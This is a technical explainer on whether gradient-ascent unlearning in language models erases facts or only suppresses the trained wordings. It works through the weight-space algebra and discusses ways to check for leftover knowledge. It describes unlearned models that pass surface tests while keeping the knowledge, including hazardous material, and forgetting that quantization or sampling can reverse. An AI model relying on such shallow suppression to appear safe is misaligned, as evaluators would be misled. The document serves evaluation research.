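# The cheapest-perturbation argument about gradient-ascent unlearning

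## What gradient ascent is asked to do, and the claim about the smallest change

Machine unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. For language models, the usual motives are to protect privacy, respect copyright and remove dangerous information. A model can reproduce home addresses and phone numbers from its training text, and European data protection law gives people a right to demand erasure of their personal data. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted texts would remove their influence, but this costs too much for a large model, so engineers adjust the existing model instead.

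Gradient ascent (GA) is the simplest such adjustment. An engineer draws up a fixed list of texts, the forget set, and trains the model until it gives those texts low probability. According to the cheapest-perturbation argument, a small change to the model is enough to make the listed sentences improbable, while removing the facts they express would take a larger one. The argument also holds that training ends at the small change because it starts from the existing model and moves in small steps. If that is right, a model can pass the obvious test of no longer completing the listed sentences and still answer questions about the same facts.

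### How a language model assigns probability to a text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Only differences between scores matter here. If the correct next token outscores its main rival by 4, it is about 55 times as likely (e to the power 4), whatever the two scores are. That difference is the logit gap. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the ones before it:

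$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The symbol θ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine every score. Large models have billions of them. The prediction loss on a text is minus the logarithm of its probability. If a model gives "1947" a probability of 0.8 after "Stephen King was born in" (treating the year as one token), the loss on that token is 0.22. If the probability falls to 0.001, the loss rises to 6.9.

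The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Ordinary training lowers the loss by repeatedly subtracting the gradient, multiplied by a small learning rate, from the weights. Gradient ascent (GA) adds this product instead, which raises the loss.

### The three losses

Write x for a prompt, y for its continuation and D_f for the forget set. GA minimises

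$$L_{GA}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

which is the same as maximising the prediction loss on the forget set. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, brought the method to language models: they took passages of 200 tokens that the GPT-Neo models had memorised and simply reversed the sign of the training objective.

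The slope of log p with respect to the correct token's score is 1 − p, so the push is 0.01 on a token with probability 0.99 and 0.99 on a token with probability 0.01. GA therefore starts gently on a text the model knows well and pushes hardest once the text is already unlikely. The logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so GA can keep pushing it down indefinitely. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) blame this runaway process for what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general abilities drop towards zero and its output turns to gibberish.

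One common remedy is a retain term. The engineer picks a second collection of texts, the retain set D_r, on which the model's behaviour should stay as it was, and adds the ordinary prediction loss on those texts:

$$L(\theta)=L_{GA}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The number α sets the trade-off between forgetting and keeping. A variant replaces the added loss with a penalty on how much the model's predicted probabilities on the retain set differ from the original model's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

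Negative preference optimization (NPO), the method that Zhang, Lin and their co-authors proposed, changes the forgetting term itself. With p_ref for the original model's probabilities and β for a positive constant, NPO minimises

$$L_{NPO}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{ref}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Its gradient is the GA gradient with a weight on each text:

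$$W=\frac{2\,p_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{p_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta+p_{ref}(y\mid x)^\beta}$$

At the start the two models are identical and W is 1, so NPO begins exactly as GA does. With β = 1, a text that has become a hundred times less likely has a weight of 0.02, so training barely affects it. With β = 0.1, the same text still has a weight of about 0.77. As β shrinks towards zero, NPO approaches GA.

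### One fact, several strings

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) uses Stephen King's birth year to separate a fact from the sentences that express it. The fact can appear as a statement ("Stephen King was born in 1947"), as the answer to "When was Stephen King born?", or as the missing word in a fill-in-the-blank sentence. It can also be tested by a multiple-choice question with 1947 as option A, where the correct output is "A" and the model never has to produce the year.

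The probability of "1947" after "Stephen King was born in" and the probability of "A" after the multiple-choice item are different functions of the same weights, although a reader would see both as reflecting one piece of knowledge. Gradient ascent on the statement puts only the first probability into the loss. The two may well fall together, because the model computes both with shared machinery, but the formula doesn't require it.

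Here, a wording means a particular string or task format in which a fact appears. According to the argument, gradient ascent should produce a form-specific patch, which is a weight change that makes the trained wording unlikely but leaves other wordings largely available. Fact-level erasure would be a weight change that removes the fact from every wording.

### The argument in five premises

1. The forgetting loss contains only the strings on the list.
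2. Many different settings of the weights make those strings unlikely.
3. Training that starts from the present weights ends at one of the settings close by.
4. The closest such setting breaks the strings locally, on the output side of the network: the last layers and the final map from internal activity to token scores.
5. Settings that erase the fact lie further away.

The conclusion is that a GA run yields a form-specific patch. "Closest" and "further" refer to the distance between the old weights and the new, normally measured in a straight line (Euclidean distance). The "cheapest" change is the smallest weight change, by the chosen measure, that meets the training requirement. For GA, that requirement has to include a threshold, such as a probability below one in a thousand for every listed string, because the loss has no lower bound and can always be reduced further.

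### Which premises are mathematics and which are measurements

The loss contains only the listed strings by definition. A retain term adds more strings, but not the untrained wordings of the fact to be forgotten. The test of success that Jang and his co-authors used also covers only a particular sequence of tokens. They count a passage as forgotten when the model reproduces its continuation, and predicts its individual tokens, no better than it does on average for text it never trained on.

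The main reason to think that many settings of the weights satisfy the loss is that a few hundred strings impose only a few hundred conditions on billions of weights. In a linear model with more weights than conditions, infinitely many settings satisfy any consistent set of equations. For a deep network the count is only suggestive, though experiments agree with it. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) ran several unlearning methods on small networks that classify handwritten digits, and matched the forget loss to that of a network retrained without the forgotten class. The resulting networks differed widely in their outputs and in how often they still recognised the class. Networks with similar weights did not always behave similarly either, so the argument needs more than the finding that a run ended near its starting weights. The size of the effect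 may not carry over from these small image classifiers to a language model.

A theorem supports the idea that training ends near where it started, but it covers a simpler situation than GA. It applies to a linear model with more weights than examples, trained by gradient descent on a squared loss. Each example's gradient is a multiple of that example's input vector, so every step is a combination of the input vectors, and the weights stay in the flat region that such steps can reach from the start. Exactly one point in that region fits all the examples, and it is the fitting point nearest to the start in straight-line distance. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) states this for any loss minimized at a single finite prediction. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) extends similar properties, including a nearly direct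 path to the solution, to a broad class of nonlinear models.

GA breaks the condition on the loss because its loss has no finite minimum, so there is no resting point that could be the nearest one. In a simplified setting (logistic regression with nearly perpendicular inputs), Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under GA, but only logarithmically under NPO. A GA run therefore ends near its start because somebody stops it there. There is good reason to stop early: when the same researchers used GA to remove 1% of the fictitious authors in TOFU, a benchmark of invented biographies, forgetting was best at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated sharply.

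Low learning rates also limit how far the weights move. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found peak rates of 0.00001 or lower on three popular unlearning benchmarks, compared with 0.0003 in the ordinary training of an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model.

Part of the linear picture still holds. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, show that GA on a linear model moves the weights only within the span of the forget-set inputs, so even a run that overshoots leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. How much of this holds for a language model is an empirical question, and the choice of optimizer complicates it. Gunasekar and colleagues show that optimizers other than plain gradient descent can reach different solutions, and that some don't reach the nearest solution even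 under their own measure of distance. Language-model unlearning commonly uses AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight separately. Premise 3 therefore supports the claim that GA finds a nearby setting much better than the claim that it finds the nearest one.

The claim that the change occurs near the output is empirical. The last layers set the token scores directly, so it is intuitive that a small change there could be enough. But a small change in an early layer can grow as it passes through the network, so which layer needs the smaller change for the same effect depends on how sensitive the scores are to each layer, which has to be calculated or measured. Some recent work points towards the output side. *PrivUn* (2026), a study of unlearning for private data, attributes shallow forgetting to modifications at the output layer, and *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific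 Directions* (2026) finds that some methods for removing a class from an image classifier rely on suppression there. Neither finding establishes that the output-side change was the smallest one available.

Premise 5 is partly logical and partly empirical. Suppose the list contains a wording of the fact. Any setting that erases the fact also makes that wording unlikely, so the settings that erase the fact are a subset of those that satisfy the loss. The nearest member of a subset can't be closer than the nearest member of the whole set, so the smallest change that erases the fact must be at least as large as the smallest change that satisfies the loss. How much larger it is has to be measured. If making one wording less likely automatically does the same to all the others, the difference is zero and the argument predicts nothing of interest. Computing the difference directly would require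 a complete list of wordings, but as Ye and colleagues stress, a questioner can always invent another format.

The limited evidence suggests that the difference is often real and sometimes absent. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) follows models along a path from their original weights to their unlearned ones. Verbatim reproduction of the forgotten text declines early, and performance on questions about its content declines later, a pattern the paper calls "first suppress, then unlearn". This fits premise 5, but the knowledge is eventually affected too, so a run that goes far enough may do more than patch.

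Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model two phrasings of the same unsafe answers, varied the order of the training stages, and then applied GA to one phrasing. Only that phrasing became unlikely in four of the six orders, while both did in the other two. The loss and the forget set were the same every time, so whether GA produces a patch or erasure depends at least partly on the model's training history.

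### Who asserts which part

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) come closest in print to premises 4 and 5, in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*. After restoring parts of unlearned models to their original state, they suggest that fine-tuning works mainly by altering how strongly the last layers draw on stored information, and that this permits "quicker adaptation" than altering the stored knowledge would. They offer this as a likely explanation and call for further study. A quick change is also not necessarily a small one. Where the loss changes fast, a short step suffices, so the two coincide for a single plain gradient step, but they can differ over a long run with an optimizer such as AdamW. The models in the restoration experiments had gone through GA with a retain term or a preference method that rewards refusals, not plain GA.

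The idea that unlearning makes a minimal weight change comes from Zhang and colleagues' quantization paper, which needs it to explain why rounding the weights to fewer digits brings forgotten text back. They attribute the small change to low learning rates and the retain term, both of which engineers choose to protect the model's other abilities, rather than to gradient ascent itself. Their hypothesis does not depend on the change being near the output or confined to one wording.

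Ye and colleagues found that GA and NPO suppress the correct answer much less in some formats than in others. They suspect that such training encourages "shortcuts", in which the model loses superficial associations between the tokens it trained on but keeps the knowledge. They do not frame this in terms of distance between weights. The theorem about the nearest solution predates GA for language models and does not concern forgetting.

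None of these works makes the whole argument. The five premises are a reconstruction that combines separate claims about different methods and models, so citing Hong's group or the quantization paper for the whole argument would overstate what they claim.

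## Computing the smallest weight change that breaks a text

Premise 5 compares how far the weights must move to make one sentence improbable with how far they must move to make every wording of its fact improbable. For small movements, a few lines of algebra give both distances. The comparison depends mainly on the gradient alignment between wordings, which is the cosine of the angle between their gradients. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The algebra shows how much smaller the first distance is at any given alignment, but the alignment in a real model must be measured.

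### One wording

The token that carries the fact, such as "1947" after "Stephen King was born in", has a logit gap m. The gradient of m, written g, lists how fast the gap rises as each weight increases. If the weights move by a small amount δ, the gap changes by about g·δ, which is each weight's rate times its movement, summed over all weights. Lowering the gap by d therefore requires g·δ = −d.

Countless movements satisfy that equation. But g·δ can never be more negative than −|g||δ| (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so any movement that works has a length of at least d/|g|. Exactly one has that length, and it points straight against the gradient:

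$$\delta^*=-\frac{d\,g}{|g|^2},\qquad |\delta^*|=\frac{d}{|g|}$$

Gradient ascent moves in this direction too. If the correct token and its main rival hold nearly all the probability, then p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and the gradient of log p is (1 − p)g. A gradient ascent step with learning rate η is therefore −η(1 − p)g, so η and p affect only the length of the step.

The gradient g can be written out explicitly for the model's final matrix, which produces the token scores. This matrix has one row of weights per token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with h, the model's internal activity at that position. The gap is therefore (row for "1947" − row for the rival)·h. Its gradient with respect to this matrix is h on the row for "1947", −h on the rival's row and zero on every other row. The smallest change to the matrix that closes the gap subtracts a multiple of h from the row for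 "1947" and adds the same multiple to the rival's row. This change has size d/(√2|h|).

A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so making one token very improbable is enough to make the whole text improbable. The GA gradient for a text is the sum of its tokens' gradients, each weighted by 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If a passage has nineteen tokens at probability 0.99 and one at 0.5, the uncertain token has a weight of 0.5 and the other nineteen together have 0.19. The uncertain token therefore starts with over 70% of the total weight, even though it may not be the token that carries the fact.

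### Several wordings of one fact

Now let the fact have N wordings. Suppose that their gap gradients all have length |g| and that every pair has cosine c. A change that lowers every gap by at least d also lowers the average gap by at least d, so it can't be shorter than d divided by the length of the average gradient. The squared length of that average is |g|²(1 + (N − 1)c)/N. Moving against the average gradient lowers all N gaps equally, so it reaches the bound exactly:

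$$\text{cost}_N=\frac{d}{|g|}\sqrt{\frac{N}{1+(N-1)c}}$$

An untrained wording with the same gradient length and the same alignment falls as well, by this share of d:

$$\text{transfer}_N=\frac{Nc}{1+(N-1)c}$$

With one trained wording, the transfer is c. If the wordings are perpendicular (c = 0), the size of the smallest weight change grows as the square root of N, and the transfer to an untrained wording is zero. If c is positive, then as N grows, that size levels off at 1/√c times its value for one wording, and the transfer approaches 1.

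By the subset reasoning behind premise 5, requiring a weight change to break more wordings can never reduce the minimum size of the change. Whether it increases the minimum depends on c. At c = 1, the formula gives the same minimum for one wording as for a thousand, and the smallest change that breaks one wording breaks all of them. So the narrow change is smaller only if c is below 1, and much smaller only if c is far below 1.

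Even a c well below 1 doesn't guarantee a patch once the gradients differ in length. If training on wording 1 lowers its gap by d, the gap of wording 2 falls by

$$d\,\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{|g_1|^2}=d\,c\,\frac{|g_2|}{|g_1|}$$

Suppose c = 0.5 and wording 2 is three times as sensitive to the weights as wording 1. Training on wording 1 until its gap falls by d then lowers the gap of wording 2 by 1.5d, while training on wording 2 until its gap falls by d lowers the gap of wording 1 by only d/6. Transfer from a statement to a question can therefore differ from transfer from the question to the statement, even though the cosine is the same. A wording that starts at a lower probability also needs a smaller drop to become unlikely.

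In part of the network, such as the final map, c can be very low. A statement and a question that both end in "1947", with the same rival token, change the same two rows of that matrix, and their alignment within it is the cosine between their internal activities. A multiple-choice item with answer "A" and rival "B" changes two other rows. If the model doesn't reuse the matrix to read its input, the statement and the multiple-choice item have exactly zero alignment in it, so any transfer between them has to come through earlier layers.

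### An example with invented numbers

As a hypothetical example, suppose each wording's gap depends on two weights. All wordings share the first weight, and each unit change in it changes the gap by 1. The second affects only that wording, and each unit change in it changes the gap by 3. Each gradient then has length √10, or about 3.16. Any two wordings share only the first weight, so c = 1/10.

All wordings start at probability 0.99, a gap of 4.595. Lowering a wording's probability to 0.01 requires a gap of −4.595, so the gap must fall by d = 9.19.

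| What the change must break | Size of the change | Movement of the shared weight | Probability of an unseen wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording | 2.9 | −0.92 | 0.975 |
| Ten wordings | 6.7 | −4.84 | 0.44 |
| A hundred wordings | 8.8 | −8.43 | 0.02 |
| Every wording, through the shared weight alone | 9.19 | −9.19 | 0.01 |

With one trained wording, nearly all of the movement goes into that wording's private weight, which falls by 2.76, and an unseen wording is barely affected, so the change is a form-specific patch. With a hundred trained wordings, each private weight moves by only 0.25, because moving the shared weight once takes less total change than moving a hundred private weights a long way. The longer list therefore shifts the training toward the fact itself, though no rule targets it. Breaking every possible wording takes 3.2 times as much change as breaking one.

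Swapping the two sensitivities reverses the outcome. If the gap changes by 3 per unit of the shared weight and by 1 per unit of the private one, c is 0.9. Breaking one wording still takes a weight change of 2.9, but the probability of an unseen wording now falls to 0.025. Moving the shared weight alone would take a change of 3.06, only 5% more than the narrow change. The loss, the forget set and the size of the demanded drop are unchanged, so whether gradient ascent patches or erases depends here on the model's sensitivity to each weight.

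A retain set can make a patch even narrower. With the original sensitivities, if the retain set contains texts that depend only on the shared weight, perhaps other facts about the same author, and their gaps must not move, then the shared weight is frozen. The smallest change now moves the private weight by 3.06, and an unseen wording stays at 0.99. This strict constraint removes the little transfer there was and makes the smallest change 5% larger. In general, it removes from g any part that lies along the retain gradients. An ordinary retain term has a weaker effect because it only penalises movement along those gradients.

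The example treats the gaps as linear functions of the weights. In a network, the gradients change as the weights change, and a drop of 9.19 isn't small. The numbers show the direction of the effects but aren't forecasts for a language model.

### Why training ends close to where it began

Gradient descent on a linear model with a squared loss ends at the solution nearest the starting weights, because its steps stay within the span of the input vectors (the set of all their weighted sums). *Direction Matters* (Wu, Braverman and colleagues, 2020) completes the proof by showing that all weight settings that fit the examples have the same displacement inside the span, so by Pythagoras any displacement outside it adds distance. The proof covers training on the full data at every step or on small random batches, provided the learning rate lets the run converge.

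*Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* gives a looser guarantee for nonlinear models. It depends on the Jacobian, a table whose rows are the gradients of each example's prediction. Let β be an upper limit on how much a unit movement of the weights can shift the predictions, and α a lower limit on how much the least responsive combination of predictions reacts. If both limits hold throughout a ball around the starting weights, and the Jacobian doesn't vary too much inside it, gradient descent on a squared loss fits the data perfectly. The final weights are at most 4β/α times as far from the starting weights as the nearest weights that fit perfectly. With smaller learning rates, the factor falls to β/α.

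For N wordings with equal gradient lengths, the factor β/α is the square root of (1 + (N − 1)c)/(1 − c). In the ten-wording example it is 1.45, so the run may end up to 5.8 times as far away as necessary, or 1.45 times under the sharper version. But changing the shared weight alone requires moving only 1.38 times the ten-wording minimum. Both versions of the guarantee therefore allow the run to end at fact-level erasure instead of a patch, so neither is strong enough for the cheapest-perturbation argument.

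The same paper also gives a lower bound, which is more directly useful here. Any weight setting that fits the data is at least the initial error divided by β away from the starting weights. For a single wording, this bound is d/|g| with |g| replaced by the largest gradient length anywhere in the region. So the formula still gives a minimum size for the weight change in a curved model, as long as we can bound how steep the gap becomes along the way.

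Neither guarantee covers an ascending loss. Yu and colleagues treat that case for a linear model with k forget examples. Stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the target values in y. One step of ascent on the squared loss is

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}+\frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top(X\theta_{t-1}-y)$$

Gradient ascent (GA) adds a weighted sum of the forget inputs to the weights, so the weight change stays in the span of those inputs. When the inputs are linearly independent, each step multiplies the error Xθ − y by a matrix whose singular values all exceed 1, so any nonzero initial error grows exponentially and the weight change grows without limit.

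In a language model, even the span isn't fixed. The gradients change direction as the weights change, so the region that training can reach changes too.

### Where a gradient-ascent run stops

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Spectral Unlearning* that NPO's loss, unlike GA's, has a floor. But the loss approaches that floor, zero, only as the probability of the text goes to zero, so NPO needs a stopping threshold as GA does. For both methods, "the smallest change" can only refer to the weight change at the moment the run first crosses the threshold.

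For one wording in a linear model, that description is exact. GA moves the weights in a straight line against g, so when they first reach the threshold, they are at the nearest point that meets it. A long enough run also makes the other wordings unlikely, but with a much larger weight change than necessary, because the trained and untrained gaps keep falling in the fixed ratio of 1 to c. In the original two-weight example with c = 0.1, an unseen wording reaches 0.01 only once the trained gap has fallen by 91.9 instead of 9.19. The total weight change is then 29, about three times the 9.19 needed when moving the shared weight alone.

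With GA, that point comes soon. GA's push starts small, so the probability of the trained wording stays above one half for about 95% of the steps before the crossing. After the crossing, the push stays close to its maximum. If the steps are small and only two tokens compete, the unseen wording reaches 0.01 after about 1.8 times as many steps as the trained one. NPO with β = 0.1 needs about 280 times as many, because its push fades. So if we know only that a GA run lasted "a bit longer than necessary", we can't assume that the change is still the smallest one. In a real model, many unrelated texts also have gradients that partly align with those of the forget set, so their probabilities would fall too.

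With a list of texts, the weights can move farther than the smallest change that breaks them all, even at the first crossing. Take two unrelated texts with perpendicular gradients of equal length, the first starting at probability 0.99 and the second at 0.5. GA initially pushes the second text fifty times as hard. By the time the first text reaches 0.01, the second text's gap has fallen by about 107, although 4.6 would have been enough. The weights have moved about ten times as far as the smallest change that breaks both texts. Under NPO with β = 0.1, they move about three times as far. Stopping training on each text as soon as it crosses the threshold avoids this excess movement.

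Learning rate and batch size also affect where the weights are when training stops early. Wu and colleagues compare two ways of training the same linear regression. Late in training, the remaining error lies along the directions in which the data vary least if the run uses full-data gradient descent, but along those in which they vary most if it uses small batches and a moderately high learning rate that later falls. Both runs would end at the same nearest solution, but if stopped early they can differ in which combinations of examples they have fitted. The proofs cover descent on a squared loss, so they suggest that GA could show a similar effect but don't establish that it does.

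The outcome far beyond the crossing depends on the rival tokens. A GA step lowers the correct token's score at the rate 1 − p and raises each rival's score in proportion to that rival's own probability. The leading rival's score therefore rises most, and it rises faster as that token becomes more probable. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du et al., 2026) points out that raising other tokens' scores satisfies the GA objective just as well as lowering the correct token's score. The paper examined models trained to forget hazardous biology with GA-type methods, including NPO. For the first token of an answer, those models gave very high scores to a few tokens, some of them rare or irrelevant. Their compliance with answer-format instructions fell from 99% to zero for NPO and for GA with a retain term. Damage this broad is hard to reconcile with the smallest change that breaks a few strings. The tests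 used publicly released checkpoints and don't show at which step the damage began.

### How the measure of size changes the answer

Euclidean distance is a conventional measure of the change, and it treats one weight moving by 10 as equal to a hundred weights moving by 1 each. The maximum norm is instead the largest movement of any single weight. Under that norm, the smallest change that lowers a gap by d moves every weight against the sign of its gradient by the same amount, which is d divided by the sum of the gradient's absolute values.

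This matters because unlearning commonly uses the AdamW optimizer. Choi and colleagues show that without its running averages and weight decay, AdamW divides each gradient entry by its own absolute value, which leaves only the sign. Sign steps are the steepest descent under the maximum norm, as plain gradient steps are under the Euclidean norm. Real AdamW keeps the running averages, so its steps are only approximately sign steps.

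In the original two-weight example, the gradient of a wording is 1 on the shared weight and 3 on the private one. A plain gradient step changes the weights in the ratio 1 to 3, and an unseen wording's gap falls by 10% as much as the trained wording's, a transfer of 10%. A sign step changes both weights by the same amount. To lower the trained gap by 9.19, each weight must move by 2.30, which lowers the unseen gap by 2.30, a transfer of 25%. The unseen wording's probability falls to 0.91 instead of 0.975. This change has a Euclidean length of 3.25, compared with a minimum of 2.91, so the sign-based run doesn't end at the Euclidean-nearest point. If the gradient is instead 3 on the shared weight and 1 on the private one, sign steps reduce the transfer from 90% to 75%.

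Premise 5 also looks different under the maximum norm, which measures only the largest change to any single weight. Moving the shared weight and every private weight by 2.30 breaks all the wordings at once, and the size of that change is still 2.30. Breaking a thousand wordings therefore takes the same size of change as breaking one, even though c is 0.1. A sign-based run on one wording still leaves a patch, but this is because the loss on that wording has zero gradient with respect to the other wordings' private weights, so they never move. Under this measure, it would be wrong to describe the patch as a smaller change than breaking every wording, although the behaviour that description predicts is much the same.

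With sign steps, training on more wordings helps less if every batch contains them all. With ten wordings in each batch, the shared weight and the ten private weights all move by 2.30, and the transfer to an eleventh wording stays at 25%. Plain gradient steps would raise it to 53%. If each batch held only one wording, pure sign steps would move the shared weight ten times as often as any private one, and the transfer would be 77%. AdamW's running averages reduce this difference, but the makeup of a batch can still matter as much as the number of wordings used in training.

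Choi and colleagues argue for a third measure. Each large weight matrix in a transformer (the standard design for language models) acts on inputs that the network has rescaled to a standard size, so they measure a change to a matrix by the most that change can stretch any vector. This measure, the spectral norm, again gives a different steepest step, which keeps the gradient's main directions but gives them all equal strength. Their experiments use optimizers built on this idea to change the training. Because the steepest step depends on the measure, a claim about "the smallest change" is incomplete without a specified measure, which should match the optimizer used in training.

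### Measured alignment between wordings

The argument requires the value of c in real models. Researchers who study training data measure something close to it, because the inner product of two texts' loss gradients also gives, to first order, how much a training step on one text changes the loss on the other.

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, took 1,000 web documents and made altered copies of each. They swapped characters, dropped 5% of the words, capitalised every other letter, or translated the text into Chinese, French or German. For a range of models, they computed each text's gradient over all weights, then compared the cosine similarity between the gradients of a document and its copy with that between unrelated English documents. In the smaller and weaker models, language and capitalisation dominated the gradient, and several kinds of copy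 were no better aligned with the original than an unrelated English text. In more capable models, the copies were consistently better aligned than unrelated texts. The same trend appeared during training, and larger models reached a given level of separation between copies and unrelated texts in fewer steps.

If this carries over to single facts, gradient ascent should spread further from the trained wording on a more capable model than on a small one. That is an inference, since Kazdan and colleagues did no unlearning. They also compared whole documents of up to 2,000 tokens, and most tokens in a document have little to do with any one fact. The cosine for the single token that carries the fact could be much higher or lower.

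Their theory arrives at the same algebra from another direction. It splits a document's gradient into a part common to all text, a part common to texts with the same meaning and a part specific to the surface form. After removing the part common to all text, let ρ be the meaning-related share of what remains (of its average squared length). Under simplifying assumptions, ρ is also the expected cosine between two texts with the same meaning. In that case, n versions of one text provide only as much independent signal as

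$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)}$$

separate texts. With ρ in place of c, the cost of breaking n wordings is the square root of this number times the cost of breaking one. At 0.1, ten wordings count as 5.3 and a hundred count as 9.2, and no list, however long, counts as more than ten. Kazdan and colleagues use the formula to estimate how much repeated meaning harms pretraining.

The part common to all text raises the raw cosine between any two texts, related or not, and moving the weights along it damages the model's language in general. A high raw cosine between two wordings is therefore weak evidence that they share a stored fact. The useful comparison is between the cosine for two wordings of a fact and the cosine for a wording and an unrelated text, as in Kazdan and colleagues' measurements.

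Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, come closer to testing ordinary paraphrase. They took 988 pairs of prompts and answers from the fine-tuning data of a language model with 1.2 billion weights, and had another model paraphrase both halves of each pair. They then checked whether each paraphrase's gradient was closer to its original's gradient than to those of other pairs with similar vocabulary. Among five candidates, the original had the closest gradient in 99.3% of cases. When they paraphrased only the prompt and let the model write its own answer, the rate dropped to 21.8%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

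The 99.3% shows that paraphrases are better aligned than different texts, but not that c is close to 1. A cosine of 0.2 would be the highest in every comparison if the other candidates had 0.1. The drop to 21.8% is at least as interesting for unlearning, because it suggests that the wording of the answer shapes the gradient much more than the wording of the question. But the answers were also much longer than the prompts (a median of 369 tokens against 21), which gave them more weight in the total. A small model's own answer may also differ from the original in content, so the drop may not be due to wording alone.

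Estimating c from the similarity of sentence embeddings, the vectors that many search systems use to compare meanings, may be unreliable. *GradientSpace* (2025) tested 500 pairs of sentences on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights and found that embedding similarity predicted gradient similarity poorly. The result may not hold for all the weights, because those gradients covered only LoRA weights, small matrices that engineers add to a model to fine-tune it with less compute.

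None of these experiments compared the formats that matter most for a forgotten fact: the statement, the question, the fill-in-the-blank sentence and the multiple-choice item, each at the token where the fact decides the answer. An engineer can make that measurement before a run starts. It takes one gradient of the logit gap for each wording. Let K be the table of inner products between the trained wordings' gradients, k the list of inner products between an untrained wording and each trained one, and **1** a list of ones. If the run lowers every trained gap by d through the smallest Euclidean change, the predicted drop in the untrained gap is

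$$k^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{1}\,d$$

This version doesn't require equal gradient lengths or equal cosines. Storage is the practical obstacle, since a single full gradient was about 4.7 gigabytes even for Hinterleitner and colleagues' small model. They avoided storing full gradients by computing inner products one weight matrix at a time and keeping only the results, which also show which layers the alignment comes from. For a run with AdamW, the inner products would have to use the optimizer's rescaled steps instead of the raw gradients. The measurement also applies only to the model tested, since Yu and colleagues found that the order of earlier training stages can determine whether a second phrasing is lost along with the first.

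## Checking whether other wordings were forgotten too

Gradient alignment predicts how far forgetting spreads from one wording of a fact to another. The direct check is to unlearn one wording and then test the model on the others.

### How to run the check

Before the run, the engineer records the probability of the correct answer in each version of the fact. For Stephen King's birth year, the versions could be the statement used for training, a paraphrase, a fill-in-the-blank sentence, a multiple-choice item whose answer is a letter, and a split-token version. In the split-token version, the model has to give the answer one character at a time, using tokens it wouldn't normally use for that answer. After the run, the engineer repeats the measurements. The transfer to each untrained version is its drop divided by the drop in the trained statement, and the engineer can compare it with the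 value predicted from the gradients.

The drops should be measured in logit gaps, because equal drops in the gap can produce very different drops in probability. If two wordings each lose 3 from their gaps, one that starts at 5 falls from 99% to 88%, while one that starts at 1 falls from 73% to 12%. The transfer is 1, even though the second wording's probability falls much more.

Generated text shows even less. *Leak@k* (2025) notes that most evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token, so the output changes only when the gap passes zero. A drop in the gap from 8 to 3 cuts the odds of the correct token by a factor of about 150 but leaves the answer unchanged. If the gap falls from 1 to −1, the answer changes, but the correct token still has a probability of 27%. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes earlier work in which random sampling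 recovered knowledge that greedy decoding had hidden. A correct answer with a 5% chance on each attempt has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in fifty attempts.

Scores that compare the meaning of two answers can also err in the opposite direction, suggesting that knowledge has survived when it hasn't. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) paired each fact to be forgotten with a similar fact to be kept, such as a detail about Hurricane Helene with the same detail about Hurricane Milton. The two correct answers in a pair had an average similarity of about 0.5, where identical answers score 1. A score of 0.5 against the right answer may therefore mean only that the model gave a plausible wrong one.

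Multiple-choice scores need a correction for guessing. With four options, a model that has no information about the answer still gives the correct letter a probability of about 25%, so a fall from 70% to 25% is complete forgetting, even though it is a relative reduction of only 64%.

The check is uninformative if the model has collapsed. A model that can no longer answer anything scores lower on every wording, so the transfer is close to 1, which looks like fact-level erasure. In one set of runs by Shao and colleagues, GA lowered the score on the forgotten facts, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, from 0.77 to 0.02. The score on the matched facts that the model was supposed to keep also fell, from 0.76 to 0.02.

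A general benchmark can miss this damage. In another set of their runs, GA unlearning lowered a model's score on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, from 81% to 79%, while its score on the matched facts fell from 0.83 to 0.08. The safer test for collapse is to ask about neighbouring facts in the same format as the forgotten one, using facts and questions that were not used in training.

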